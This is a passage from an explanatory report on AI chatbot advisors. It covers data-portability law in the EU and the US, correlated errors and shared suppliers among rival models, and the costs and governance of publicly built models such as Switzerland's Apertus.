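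At the start of 2026 the Commission had not designated any chatbot under the DMA, but that January it opened proceedings on how Google must let competing AI services use the Android features available to Gemini. The Commission was also considering whether ChatGPT's search function was large enough to fall under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act. Those rules would require outside audits and give researchers access, which would help expose steering, but they wouldn't let users move their chats.

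The United States has no general federal right to data portability, but about 20 states have privacy laws that include one. Virginia's covers only data the consumer provided, much like Article 20 of the GDPR. California defines personal information to include inferences about a person, and its attorney general concluded in 2022 that companies must disclose those inferences on request. On paper, a Californian can demand more of an advisor's memory than a German can under Article 20. Utah passed a stronger law in 2025 that requires companies to exchange data through open protocols, but it was written for social media.

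### Whether rivals are independent

Advisors from different companies often give very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers described time as either a river or a weaver. Across 100 open-ended requests, the average similarity in meaning between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%.

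Competing advisors can give similar answers without any collusion, because developers train their models on much the same text, some of it written by other models. It matters little if two advisors suggest the same metaphor, but researchers who study "algorithmic monoculture", in which many decisions depend on the same or similar systems, worry more about shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

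To see what this does to a second opinion, suppose two advisors each get 10% of multiple-choice questions wrong, with four options per question. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time and would agree on a wrong option in a third of those cases. When they agreed, the chance that they were wrong would be

0.0033 / (0.81 + 0.0033) ≈ 0.4%

Now suppose that half of one advisor's errors fall on the same questions as the other's, and that they then choose the same wrong option 60% of the time. The chance becomes

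0.03 / (0.85 + 0.03) ≈ 3.4%

so a shared answer is about eight times as likely to be wrong. It is still better than one advisor's answer alone.

This research is about what models learn in training, but an operator's secret instruction to favour a sponsor affects only its own advisor, so a rival's answer could well expose it. Slants from training also differ between models. In the giraffe test, GPT-5.6 was much less biased than the Claude and Gemini models.

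Some apparent rivals share suppliers. Perplexity sends users' questions to other companies' models, and Copilot relies partly on OpenAI's, according to Momentic. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent computing from Amazon and Microsoft, and Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic. On 18 November 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users.

American companies run six of the seven advisors in Momentic's ranking, which together had about 96% of the visits in October 2026. The US government could give all six the same order at once. To reduce this risk, a user can consult advisors under different governments, such as ChatGPT, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral's Le Chat. Agreement between an American and a Chinese advisor about Taiwan is better evidence than agreement between two American ones, because the two governments would want to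 push the answer in opposite directions.

### Models built with public money

Switzerland's Apertus is probably the best test so far of whether a public body, which may have no sponsors to please, can build a useful model. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and a full account of the training data, which covers more than 1,000 languages. Outsiders can therefore look for the source of a slant in the model's answers, which they can rarely do with a company's model.

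Its developers compared it with Meta's Llama 3, from 2024, so it was at least a year behind the leading open-weight models when it came out. They estimated that the main training run for the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors, or

4,096 × 90 × 24 ≈ 8.8 million processor-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, training the model would cost about $18 million, not counting salaries and earlier experiments. Most governments could afford this once, but keeping up with companies that release a new model every few months would cost far more.

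Apertus has not attracted a mass audience. The telecommunications company Swisscom offers it to businesses, and the nonprofit Public AI put it on a free chat website. Momentic's ranking covers general advisors whose sites get more than about 50 million visits a month, and none of them is publicly run.

A public operator could, however, host a stronger open-weight model instead of training its own. Suppose a quarter of Switzerland's nine million residents each asked five questions a day, for a total of about 4.1 billion a year. At the list price of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a 1,000-token question and a 1,000-token answer together cost about half a cent, so the annual bill would be about $21 million, or $2.40 per resident. Long conversations and staff would add to that. The country would also inherit whatever DeepSeek had trained into the weights.

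Governments can also rent a closed model. Britain's trial of GOV.UK Chat in late 2024 used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the government operated the chatbot but depended on another operator for the model.

A public operator still holds all five powers. It can read users' questions and edit the system prompt, and a parliament can end the service by cutting its budget. The developers of Apertus tuned its answers on controversial subjects to a published charter of Swiss values, including neutrality and consensus. Publishing the charter lets people object to it, but someone still had to decide what it would say.

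A state-run advisor also removes a barrier to political interference, because a minister who wants to see conversations or change an answer before an election no longer has to persuade or compel an outside company. An independent board, like those that oversee some public broadcasters, would restore part of that barrier, as would private hosting with a published system prompt. Swiss users who trust neither the board nor the ministry can download the smaller Apertus model and run it on an ordinary laptop, where it needs about 4 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight.
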